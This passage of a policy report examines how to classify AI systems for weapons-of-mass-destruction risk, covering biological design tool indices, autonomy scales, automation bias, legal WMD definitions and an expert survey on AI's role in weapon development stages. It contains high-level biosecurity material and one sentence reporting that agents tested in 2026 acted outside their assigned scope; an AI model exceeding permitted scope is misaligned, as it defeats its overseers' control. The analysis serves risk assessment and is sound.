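Lawmakers anticipated some of this. The European Commission has to adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology requires it, and California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions. An analyst citing any of these numbers should give its date, and should not compare counts of "frontier models" from different years as if the term had always meant the same thing.

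### The index of biological tools

Many specialised tools use far less compute than ESM3. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, surveyed them in 2025 without using a compute line at all. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes the method. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, ranging from protein engineering to vaccine design and the automation of experiments. Their search turned up 1,131 tools, which they cut to a shortlist of 57 at the leading edge. They then assessed each shortlisted tool for abilities relevant to misuse and for its maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score. (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the total as 1,107. The shortlist is the same size in both accounts.)

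RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they deserve case-by-case follow-up. The other 29, about half, need no immediate action. The 23% and 61.5% that Bengio and colleagues quote come from this index. The 61.5% represents only eight of the 13 Red tools. The numbers are small enough that moving two tools from one group to another would change the percentages noticeably.

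The openness of the Red tools also partly reflects the scoring, which counts availability, so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than a closed one with the same abilities. A more telling result, reported in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, is that the researchers found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant abilities and its accessibility. Developers do not seem to have been holding back the more dangerous tools. At least one component was open source in 82.5% of the tools on the whole shortlist.

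Outsiders cannot check the ratings. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools were on the shortlist. Publishing a ranked list of dangerous software would be a security risk, but without one, nobody outside the project can look up the compute of the 13 Red tools and determine which laws cover them. The index can support little more than the use Zakaria proposes, which is choosing tools for deeper assessment.

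### What a frontier-only analysis misses, and whether it matters

An analysis limited to frontier models would leave out all the specialised tools on that shortlist. It would also miss a different group of developers, since the 57 tools come from 24 countries. Zakaria notes that many such tools need only modest compute and open data. Export controls on advanced chips therefore do little to limit them. Content filters and trained refusals were designed for chatbots and do not carry over easily to these tools, and nobody can recall an open tool after its release.

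The choice of models also affects the policy conclusions. A study that covers only frontier models will recommend actions for a few large companies. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND's Guerra is more worried about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about the proprietary ones that drug companies already keep to themselves. She proposes tiered access, under which legitimate scientists could still work with the datasets that are easiest to misuse. But restrictions on public data may slow useful research, a problem that hardly arises in a study of chatbots.

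However, specialised tools are most useful to people who already know what to do with them, and there are few such people. Sandbrink (2023) argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that language models lower the barriers for non-experts, while biological design tools extend what sophisticated actors can do. If the number of people who could attempt an attack matters most, general-purpose models are the wider concern. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that these models can also run some of the specialised tools.

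The reply gives a persuasive reason to study general-purpose models first, but it does not justify studying only them. Sandbrink himself expected the combination of these models and biological tools to be the worst case, because it could increase the maximum possible harm and enable many more people to cause it. The argument that general-purpose models matter more because they can run biological tools is also a reason to include the tools. If part of a chatbot's danger comes from the tools it can operate, a study of the chatbot has to cover what those tools can do.

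For a study of biological weapons, a workable rule is to include general-purpose models above a stated and dated compute threshold, and to include specialised tools based on what they can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Combinations of the two need their own entry. Illinois's text excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the frontier model "did not materially contribute". If a chatbot passes a request to a protein tool and the tool does the difficult part, lawyers could dispute whether the chatbot materially contributed.

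## Classifying a system from decision support to autonomous agent

A chatbot and the same model with tools fall on the same side of any compute threshold, but they differ in what they can do. If a scientist asks about an experiment, the chatbot can only describe it, while the model with tools may be able to order the supplies, run the instruments and analyse the results. Analysts need a way to record that difference. The EU's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy" but includes no scale, and regulators disagree about what "AI agent" and "agentic AI" mean.

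### Agents and agentic AI

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) attempts to clarify these terms by collecting existing definitions, identifying the features they cite most often, and matching those features to the elements of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account of the paper, gives the counts. All 18 sources that the OECD reviewed mention objectives and outputs, and the outputs are typically actions. Most definitions also mention autonomy. Influence on the environment, adaptiveness and inference come up often but not in every source, and many sources only imply inference. Only four sources discuss data or input.

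Chatbots and agents both infer, but they differ in their outputs. A chatbot produces text for somebody to read, whereas an agent takes actions towards a goal.

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of the paper, distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI. An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task and work on it for long periods with little supervision. By these definitions, the model with tools is an AI agent. If it handed a literature search to a second agent and the statistics to a third, the group would be agentic AI.

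Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for France's data protection authority, finds no universally accepted definition of "AI agent" or "agentic AI". Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, also acknowledges that definitions vary. In a passage Darous quotes, the ICO applies "agentic AI" to language models that developers have combined with other tools, so a single model with tools qualifies. Spain's regulator defines an AI agent as a system that uses language models. This excludes robot vacuum cleaners, which Darous gives as an example of the older meaning of "agent".

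In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven legal and policy frameworks with the technical documentation of six developers and found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations, which mostly treat agents like any other AI system. They also think "agentic AI" should not be reserved for groups of agents, because a single model that pursues a goal through tools already has the features that make agents risky. The OECD's distinction is useful for describing how engineers have built a system, but for weapons analysis Osmond and Jego are right, because a safety rule that applied only to groups of agents would miss most of the risk.

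### Ladders of autonomy

Graded scales of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The scale in the OECD's paper has four levels, according to PPC Land. A system with "no-action" autonomy makes recommendations, and only a person can act. A system with "low-action" autonomy acts once a person approves, one with "medium-action" autonomy acts unless a person stops it, and one with "high-action" autonomy acts without human involvement.

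In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels, each named after the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without the user's involvement. Their running example is an agent whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

1. The user is an operator. The user plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report. It takes no action that the user has not requested or approved.
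2. The user is a collaborator. The two agree a plan and divide the work, so the agent might read reports while the user analyses data. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences along the way. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking over.
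4. The user is an approver. The agent gets in touch only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants a signature for a consequential action.
5. The user is an observer. The agent makes every decision. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

*TrustX* adopts these levels to classify agents that companies build for themselves. The top level is mostly theoretical for now. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Anyone who writes "a level 3 agent" has to name the scale, because the compendium shows that the numbers can easily mislead. Level 2 on one scale means the AI is a "consultant" to a person, while level 3 on the scale from Feng and colleagues means the person is a consultant to the AI.

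The same model with the same tools can operate at any of the five levels, because autonomy in this sense is a choice its developers make. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

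This ladder has a serious limitation for weapons analysis because it counts the user's involvement as a limit on the agent. That makes sense when the user is a careful official, but not when the user wants to cause harm and will approve everything. Feng and colleagues come close to this point when they note that a developer's safety policy might rate an agent that can earn revenue by itself as more dangerous than one that needs approval, even though the risks are similar if approval takes a single click. They also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so a level 4 system might seek approval from software rather than a person.

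### Profiles instead of a single number

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes an agent along four dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the agent's capacity to act without outside direction, and efficacy is its power to change its environment. Goal complexity is how complicated an aim it can pursue, and generality is the range of tasks it can do.

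| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | No useful task |
| 1 | Does one task alone, with direct oversight of everything else | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over | One goal that needs a complex sequence of actions | A group of closely related tasks |
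| 3 | Does most tasks but needs a person's input on critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into simpler ones | Several different kinds of task |
| 4 | Does every task in certain circumstances, with a person overseeing the exceptions | Balances and orders many goals, some of them difficult | Most kinds of human mental work |
| 5 | Does every task without oversight | Sets its own goals and interprets vague instructions | All human mental work |

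Efficacy combines judgements of how much an agent can change its environment and what type of environment it is. The agent's impact may be limited, intermediate or comprehensive. A simulated environment, such as a computer game, is the least consequential. In a mediated environment the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output, and in a physical one it acts on objects directly. A system that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. An agent with limited impact scores 1 in a simulated environment, 2 in a mediated one and 3 in a physical one. Each step up in impact adds a point, so comprehensive control of a physical environment scores 5.

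Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scheme to four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, so a single scale of autonomy would rank them together, even though AlphaGo can only play Go and Claude can operate a computer. A profile that keeps the four scores separate shows this difference, but adding them up would obscure it. Waymo's car would total 14 and Claude 13, although a self-driving taxi seems unlikely to contribute to a weapons programme.

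The profile does not account for what is at stake in a system's environment. The missile-warning program can do very little except alert an officer, so its impact is limited and its environment is mediated. That gives it an efficacy of 2, the same as ChatGPT-3.5. The matrix distinguishes physical environments from mediated ones, but an alert that reaches a head of government may matter far more than a robot that moves boxes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix only as a rough guide and call for more specific analysis of each sector. A weapons analyst should therefore record the worst plausible consequence of an error next to the score.

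Osmond and Jego object to levels of any kind. In their view, software becomes an agent when developers put a model in a loop in which it reasons, acts, observes the result and repeats, and this is a change of structure rather than degree. On their account, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller one has plenty if it runs in such a loop with permission to alter a database. They are right that the loop is a dividing line, but systems that run in one still differ in how much they can do without approval. One may need approval for every purchase, for example, and another for none. Osmond and Jego also want regulators to look at an agent's permissions and the barriers around it, both of which vary by degree.

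### How tools affect a test result

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment. Tools let it do more, and access to outside information lets it draw on more than what it learned in training. This affects how to interpret tests of dangerous capabilities. A biology test of the model alone measures what it can recall and work out. If the tester adds a database and a protein model, the test measures what all three can do together, so a low score for the model alone is poor evidence that the version with tools is safe.

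To find out what tools contribute, a tester has to give the same model the same tasks with and without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has tools, scores a point higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on three of the four dimensions. But it is also a newer model and may be better even without tools, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from them.

Help from a person during the test also affects the score. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring the least human involvement with which the agent succeeds. The tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a target score, the tester adds a person who only approves or rejects its actions, then one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. For weapons risk, the tester should also record the helper's level of expertise, because an agent that succeeds with a novice's approval is much more worrying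 than one that needs a specialist's advice.

### Five things to record

An analyst can write down the answers to five questions about each setting where people use a model, instead of assigning a single label.

1. What may the system do? Reading files, making recommendations, spending money and operating equipment are separate permissions.
2. Which tools does it hold, including any specialised models?
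3. How long does it run before a person checks its work?
4. Who can stop it, and is that a person or another program?
5. Can that person judge whether the output is right, with the time and information available?

The answers describe what the developer or operator intended. Agents tested in 2026 acted outside the scope their developers had assigned, so the analyst should also record what the system has actually done. The analyst should make a new record when the system's tools or permissions change. Feng and colleagues propose a similar rule for "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would confirm the highest level at which an agent operates. A certificate would lapse if the agent's tools or environment changed.

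Suppose three organisations use the same general-purpose model. A company offers it to the public as a chatbot. A government office uses it to review applications to export laboratory equipment, and issues a licence when an official clicks to accept the model's recommendation. A university laboratory has it run experiments to improve an enzyme for washing powder.

| Question | Answering the public | Advising the export official | Running the laboratory workflow |
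|---|---|---|---|
| What may it do? | Write text | Read applications, recommend a decision, and issue a licence after approval | Plan experiments, run instruments and order supplies within a budget |
| Which tools? | None | Licence records and a company register | A protein model, laboratory instruments and an ordering system |
| How long unchecked? | One reply | The whole review of an application | Overnight or longer |
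| Who can stop it? | The user, or the company | The official, or the head of the office | The laboratory manager |
| Can that person judge the output? | A chemist often can, a beginner often cannot | Only by reading the application separately | The final results, yes. Hundreds of separate steps, hardly. |
| OECD scale | No-action | Low-action | Medium-action |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
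| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy 2, efficacy 2 | Autonomy 3, efficacy 3 | Autonomy 4, efficacy 3 |

The placements on the scales are judgements, and small design changes would alter them. If the laboratory manager had to approve each experiment, for example, the workflow would drop to low-action on the OECD's scale.

Most people would call the export office's software decision support, and it is one step from the bottom of the OECD's scale. On the ladder from Feng and colleagues, it is one step from the top, because the system does the whole review and the official only signs. The rankings differ because the OECD's scale depends on who authorises the final act, while the ladder depends on how much the user takes part in the work before it.

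### Why decision support does not guarantee human control

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good automated advice and trust one's own judgement. Both have contributed to deaths in air defence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Errors in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Algorithm aversion contributed in 1988, when the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian civilian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected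 the identification.

In an experiment published in final form in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn also asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Each participant had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, the participant received advice and could change the answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct. In a control condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answers.

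Participants who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of switching was 19% for people least familiar with the technology, 29% for those in the middle, and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing too much confidence. More skilled participants switched less often after AI advice. The rate was about 18% for people who got every practice round right and over 25% for those who got none right.

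These figures measure switching, which is not always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to listen to advice. The 23% is therefore not a rate of automation bias, but the experiment does show that people's background affects how much they defer to an AI.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. To separate good changes of answer from bad ones, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye. Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of these trials. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and across the whole experiment they changed 14% of their answers after advice, compared with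 23% for the public. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, as a sensible user should.

This suggests that training may help the export office. However, the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public only 52%, so the cadets already needed advice less. The two surveys were also three years apart, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove military training made the difference. A classroom exercise with aircraft silhouettes also differs greatly from reviewing applications all day, when most recommendations are right and the official has a queue to clear.

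Making the software more accurate does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If the system is right 99 times in a row, the official has little reason to read the hundredth file carefully.

Speed makes checking even harder. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven Smart System, a military decision-support system, needed only 20 people to match the performance of an earlier targeting cell that had more than 2,000. People still made the decisions, but there were far fewer of them to notice an error. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the greater danger in military AI comes from how people use and over-rely on it, rather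 than from the technology itself.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, studied incidents with Tesla cars, airliners and air defence, and concluded that training, design and working procedures can all reduce automation bias. The most effective designs make people check the output independently. In the export office, the official could record a provisional decision before seeing the system's recommendation. The office could also add a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and count how many the official catches before any licence is issued. If the official catches almost none, the analyst should classify the system as one that issues licences by itself, whatever its permissions.

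## Separating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

The export office's software could mistakenly let through a fermentation tank, a chemical reactor or a part for a uranium centrifuge. Each could contribute to a different kind of weapon, and these weapons differ in how hard they are to make, who could make them and how many people they could kill. Official documents often group them under one name, but they define that name in different ways.

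### From the atomic bomb to the grenade

The United Nations definition of weapons of mass destruction dates from August 1948, when the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments had to decide which weapons were outside its remit. The definition covers atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to these. A new kind of weapon must meet that test of destructiveness, but the named types count however much damage they do, so a chemical shell that kills three soldiers is a weapon of mass destruction.

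Governments have since written many other definitions. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University collected dozens of official ones in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (2012). The narrowest cover only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Others add radiological weapons or high explosives, and the widest include other means of mass disruption, such as cyberattacks. Carus recommended returning to the 1948 wording.

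The US government alone uses several definitions of "weapon of mass destruction". *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019) quotes one from the Defense Department, under which the weapon must be chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear and capable of "a high order of destruction" or of causing mass casualties. This definition excludes the means of delivery if it is separable from the weapon. It therefore covers a warhead but may not cover the missile carrying it, and AI that improves the missile's guidance does not, strictly speaking, improve a weapon of mass destruction.

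Under the definition in *50 USC 2302*, the weapon must also be intended or able to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people" through toxic chemicals, a disease organism or radiation. The section gives no figure for "significant".

American criminal law defines weapons of mass destruction much more broadly. Section 2332a of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2020), covers four classes of weapon and sets no minimum number of victims. Three are weapons that use toxic chemicals, weapons involving a biological agent or toxin, and weapons designed to release dangerous levels of radiation. The fourth is any "destructive device", a term from firearms law that includes bombs, grenades and rockets with more than four ounces of propellant, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Q&A on the News*. Prosecutors used this class to charge the surviving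 suspect in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, in which home-made bombs killed three people.

| Definition | Does it cover a home-made bomb? | Does it cover a chemical weapon that could kill only a few people? |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1948 | No | Yes, if the chemical is lethal |
| US Defense Department | No | No, because it could not cause mass casualties |
| U.S. Code, title 50, section 2302 | No | Probably not, unless its maker intended to harm many people |
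| U.S. Code, title 18, section 2332a | Yes | Yes |

The criminal definition suits prosecutors, who want to be able to seek a life sentence for a bombing whatever the death toll, but it is a poor basis for studying AI and mass casualties. An analyst who counted federal charges of using a weapon of mass destruction could end up with a list of mostly ordinary bombs.

Such a count would also mix different offences, because Congress has changed the definition of a weapon of mass destruction several times since adding it in 1994. The chemical class originally covered only "poison gas", and Congress broadened it in 1996. From 1998 to 2004 the offence excluded chemical weapons as defined in another section, which left most of them to a different statute. In 2002 Congress replaced "a disease organism" with wording that also covers toxins.

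### Treaties that define weapons by purpose

Defining a weapon is harder for the two main disarmament treaties in this area than for criminal law, because many of the materials they cover also have peaceful uses. Banning those materials would close factories and laboratories. Chlorine, for example, was used as a weapon in the First World War, and industry now uses it in many ordinary products. Both treaties therefore define a weapon partly by its intended use.

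The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and has 189 member states. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), members may not develop, make, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A vaccine laboratory can keep a dangerous bacterium, but it would find it hard to justify storing a thousand times what its research needs.

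The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. It counts toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients for making them, as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The convention also lists particular chemicals in schedules, but the ban does not depend on them, so it also covers a chemical invented after 1997 if somebody makes it to poison people.

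Toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, fall under both treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention explicitly covers them "whatever their origin or method of production". The Chemical Weapons Convention covers them because it defines a toxic chemical by its "chemical action on life processes", regardless of origin. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the OPCW, which implements the chemical treaty, classes a misused toxin as both a chemical and a biological weapon. Ricin and saxitoxin are the only toxins on the chemical treaty's schedules, but a 2023 report by OPCW experts confirms that the general purpose criterion prohibits the misuse of any other toxin.

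The overlap has a scientific basis. According to a legal note from the United Nations, toxins cannot reproduce and so cannot cause transmissible disease. Like chemicals, they harm only those exposed to them. Chemists can also synthesise some toxins without any organism, which makes them even more similar to chemical weapons.

If an AI developer has one team test its model on chemistry and another on biology, each could assume that the other is covering toxins. Leaving toxins untested would matter because the experts Bajema and Zarka consulted thought that AI's contribution to new chemical agents would lie mostly in toxins. The simplest solution is to give toxins their own line in the test plan and to group them with chemicals when estimating casualties, because toxins, like chemicals, do not spread from person to person.

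The treaties help less in deciding whether a model is dangerous. The toxicity predictor from the test cases gives the same estimate to a drug company and a poisoner. The treaties would distinguish these users by their purposes, but a capability test measures only what the model can do. The general purpose criterion is still useful to developers because it shows that a filter that checks for a fixed list of agents is narrower than the ban, which also covers unlisted ones.

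### Adding and dropping letters

Besides CBRN, writers use CBN, which leaves out radiological weapons, and CBRNE, which adds explosives. They sometimes use the abbreviations interchangeably despite these differences.

Dropping the R from CBRN excludes radiological weapons, which have little in common with nuclear bombs except radioactivity. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and few states can produce it, whereas a radiological device could use radioactive sources from a hospital or factory. If a CBN study finds that AI gives little help with nuclear weapons because fissile material is hard to get, a reader who mistakes it for a CBRN study will wrongly extend that finding to radiological devices. Leaving these devices out is still more honest about the evidence, since researchers have paid them much less attention.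 Bajema and Zarka, for example, examined only the other three types of weapon.

Two studies that cover the same category of CBRN risk may address different questions. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan et al., 2025) has separate sections on chemical, biological and nuclear matters, each written by different specialists. The chemical and biological sections cover misuse by states and other actors, while the nuclear section covers AI in existing command systems, so the three sections do not support a single finding about "AI and CBN risk".

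Adding explosives has a larger effect on the statistics because bombings are far more common than attacks of any of the other four types. A trend in "CBRNE incidents" is therefore mostly a trend in bombings. Emergency services have good reason to use the longer abbreviation, since the same crews may respond to both bombs and chemical releases. An analyst of AI misuse might also include explosives because a chatbot could help with them. But the results for explosives need to be reported separately, or they will obscure the results for the other four types.

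### How the types differ

The table compares the four types on six points. The entries on materials, skill, industry and data come mainly from Bajema and Zarka, except those on radiological weapons.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material barriers | Large quantities of precursors are hard to get | Governments control dangerous organisms, but much of the equipment is ordinary | Hospitals and industry hold the sources under licence | Highest, because fissile material needs vast and expensive plants |
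| Hands-on skill | High, especially for safe handling | High, because living things are unpredictable | Probably lower, though the material endangers its handlers | Very high, across many kinds of engineering |
| Overlap with civilian industry | Large | Large and growing fast | Large for the sources, which have medical and industrial uses | Small, and governments regulate it closely |
| Data for AI to learn from | Fairly accessible | Companies hold much of it, and public databases face funding cuts | Little studied | Basic science is public, weapon designs are secret |
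| Spread after release | Limited to the people and places exposed | Some agents pass from person to person and others do not | Contamination can last for years but does not multiply | Fallout can travel far but does not multiply |
| Historical record | Repeated use by states, and by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s | Rare. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001 | No known attack with mass casualties | Two bombs, which the United States dropped in 1945 |

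AI mostly supplies information, so it makes the most difference where a lack of information holds people back. The main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting material such as plutonium, since the basic physics has been in textbooks for decades. Information and ordinary laboratory equipment bring a group closer to a biological weapon than to a nuclear one, although the work still takes practice. For many traditional chemical weapons, the methods are old and effective, so there is less for AI to improve.

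The row on spread separates biological agents from one another as well as from the other types. Anthrax does not normally pass between people, so the number of deaths depends on how many people an attacker can expose, whereas people exposed to a transmissible virus can infect others. For casualty estimates, an anthrax letter therefore has more in common with a chemical attack than with a pandemic. "Biological risk" covers both attacks that might kill a handful of people and attacks that might kill millions.

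### A survey of experts, stage by stage

In September 2025, Bajema and Zarka published one of the few studies to cover three weapon types with a single method. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, paid for it. Because there are hardly any known cases of somebody using AI to develop these weapons, the researchers relied on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements.

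The team began with a literature review and interviews, which they used to write a survey of about 150 questions. Respondents rated their agreement with statements for some questions and wrote answers for others. They were directed to the weapon types they knew about and could skip questions outside their field. Most core questions had 20 to 42 respondents for nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 for biological weapons and 17 to 34 for chemical weapons. Most respondents were from the United States and allied countries. The team then held a workshop where experts discussed the results and imagined plausible scenarios.

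The study starts from the premise that machine-learning models need large amounts of relevant examples, so AI can directly affect only the parts of weapons development that people have turned into data or handed over to computer-controlled machines. Genomes are already digital, for example, but an operator's feel for when a process is going wrong in a particular piece of equipment is not. Technologies such as 3D printers and laboratory robots could extend AI's influence because they turn digital instructions into physical things.

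Bajema and Zarka divide the path to a weapon into five stages. The findings for each are as follows.

| Stage | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Helps with simulations and searching old literature, but advanced states have already refined their designs | The largest gains, because AI speeds up design and the search for ideas | Strong agreement that AI can predict toxicity, for which tools already exist |
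| Acquisition | Some help with supply chains, none with the basic lack of fissile material | Helps less experienced people work out what they need, though screening and physical controls remain | One of the stages where AI is most useful, though large quantities are still hard to obtain |
| Production | Small gains in making non-nuclear parts | Automation helps, mainly well-resourced actors | Better control of processes, but no replacement for skilled and careful chemists |
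| Weaponisation | Better simulations, but assembly still needs experience | Little help, partly because there is little relevant data | Some design help, but experts still have to experiment |
| Delivery | Better missile guidance and faster analysis of warning data | Help with planning, though weather and biology make the result uncertain | Help with planning, on much the same terms |

Across all three types, AI helps more with digital work than with physical work. A simulation can test thousands of designs in a day, but a design that works in a simulation may fail in the lab. The respondents repeatedly mentioned tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn through repetition and find hard to write down. An actor must complete every stage, so a large gain in research may be worth little to a group that is stuck at production.

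The experts also thought that AI helps people with skills and money much more than it helps novices. The study calls it "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Several thought that anyone who needs a chatbot for basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. In biology, AI would most help state programmes and trained scientists who know nothing about weapons.

Bajema and Zarka also object to how other analysts treat intent. They argue that a tool that makes an attack easier adds no danger unless somebody wants to attack, and most groups that want to kill can do so more simply with guns and bombs. According to the experts, even the groups that do pursue chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons tend to stick with methods they know. This is a fair criticism of studies that assume attackers will do whatever a model makes possible. But intent may depend on ability, since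 a group that has never considered a biological weapon because it seemed impossible might reconsider if a chatbot made it look practical.

The verdict is therefore "evolution" rather than "revolution", because AI is making parts of the process faster and cheaper but has not removed the main barriers for any of the three types. The recommendations also differ by type. They include stronger public health systems for biological threats, and tighter export controls, inspections and international norms on AI in nuclear forces for nuclear weapons.

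The experts agreed most strongly about disinformation, which they ranked with operational planning as the most immediate danger. Nearly all thought generative AI could spread false reports and make a biological attack harder to respond to. A false report of a chemical attack could also cause panic. That would be a serious harm, but no official definition that requires a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would cover it.

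The workshop also identified a shift from mass casualties on a battlefield towards smaller attacks, such as assassination and sabotage. The Defense Department's definition would exclude many of these because it requires mass destruction. Even if chemical and biological attacks were becoming more frequent, an analyst who used this definition might conclude that the threat from weapons of mass destruction was falling.

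### How much weight the survey can bear

The survey measured what experts believe about AI. Their beliefs are useful where nobody has better evidence, but the experts may all be wrong in the same direction. Bajema and Zarka deliberately chose people who advise or support governments. These people know a great deal about past weapons programmes and may therefore expect future ones to look similar.

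The samples are small. With 17 respondents, one changed answer moves the result by about six percentage points. The report describes its findings in words such as "most" and "strong consensus" rather than percentages, so a reader cannot tell a narrow majority from a near-unanimous one. Different people also answered about different weapons, so the finding that AI matters more for biology than for nuclear weapons could partly reflect a difference in how biologists and nuclear engineers regard AI.

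The findings also conflict somewhat on how much AI helps in scaling up biological production. Survey respondents saw AI and automation as a major help, but the workshop summary describes AI's effect on this step as limited. The two findings can both hold if the help goes mainly to actors who already have good facilities, but quoting only one of them would be misleading.

The study's most serious limit is its age. It came out in September 2025 after a year's work, so its respondents were judging models older than those of 2026. They held that AI cannot replace skill at troubleshooting, which means finding out why an experiment has failed. But o3 outperformed most experts at troubleshooting in the virology test that Bengio and colleagues cite. Answering questions about a failed experiment is easier than rescuing one at the bench, so the test does not refute the respondents, but it suggests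 that some of what they called tacit knowledge can be written down.

Bajema and Zarka expected their assessment to become outdated. They wrote that it would change if AI could control robots well enough to do hands-on work, or if general-purpose models matched human knowledge in every field. Their conclusions about materials should last longest, because a better model does not produce materials such as plutonium.

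### Whether pandemics should come first

Much of the concern about AI and weapons focuses on engineered pandemics. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay for *Time* magazine, think it has gone too far. They begin with a 2023 demonstration in which Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a box of test tubes to a briefing beside the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if properly assembled, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration was a powerful warning about access to information but much weaker evidence of what novices could do, because Casagrande was a scientist and nobody in the room had to assemble anything.

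Hersman and Nelson accept that AI has lowered the barriers to causing a pandemic, and they welcome companies' testing for this risk. They object that the field has concentrated on a single scenario, in which a lone terrorist makes a virus, and has given less attention to terrorist groups, states, chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread.

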